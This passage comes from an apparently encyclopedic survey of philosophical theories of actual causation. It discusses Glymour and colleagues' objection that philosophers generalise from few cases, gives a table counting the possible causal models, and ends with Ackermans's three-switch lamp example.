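A similar experiment would be useful for the coffee. In their response, Blanchard and Schaffer in effect assume that anyone who understands the story has a variable for neutralisation. An experimenter could look for that variable independently, for example by asking people to retell the story or draw a diagram. The experimenter could then check whether those who include neutralisation are the ones who deny that the antidote saved the king.

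### How few structures anyone has tried

In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and eight colleagues objected more broadly that philosophers generalise from intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that cases with more causes raise new puzzles. They also saw no reason to treat philosophers' verdicts as a standard for everyone else, and found little psychological research on whether the theories describe ordinary people's judgments.

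Counting models shows how small the fraction is. The count includes models in which several variables directly influence one effect, every variable has two values, and every input makes a difference in at least some circumstances. Isomorphic models count as one.

| Variables feeding into the effect | Different models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 4 | 1,952 |
| 5 | 18,664,632 |

The literature covers all four models with two inputs: the two rocks at the thin window, the gardener and the queen, a single rock at the thick window, and two switches that have to match. It covers only a few of the 34 models with three inputs, and allowing intermediate variables would make the totals much larger. Philosophers also invent and repeat the familiar cases because they create problems for someone's definition, so the cases are not a random sample.

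This seriously weakens the claim that a definition is correct because it handles the standard cases. It weakens the argument from identical structure less, because that argument needs only one genuine pair, however unusual. But the pairs can't show how often structure fails to determine people's judgments, and a rule about defaults that works for a dozen stories may fail for many others.

A model that Ackermans constructed for a proof is an example of the unexplored cases. Its three inputs can be pictured as switches A, B and C, which control a lamp. If C is down, the lamp lights when A and B are in the same position. If C is up, it lights when at least one of A and B is down. In the case at issue, all three switches are down, so the lamp is on. Factual difference-making implies that C's being down is not a cause of the light. Ackermans's fully counterfactual variant implies that it is, although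 the two definitions agree on every case that Andreas and Günther discuss. Ackermans reports having no clear intuition about cases of this kind.
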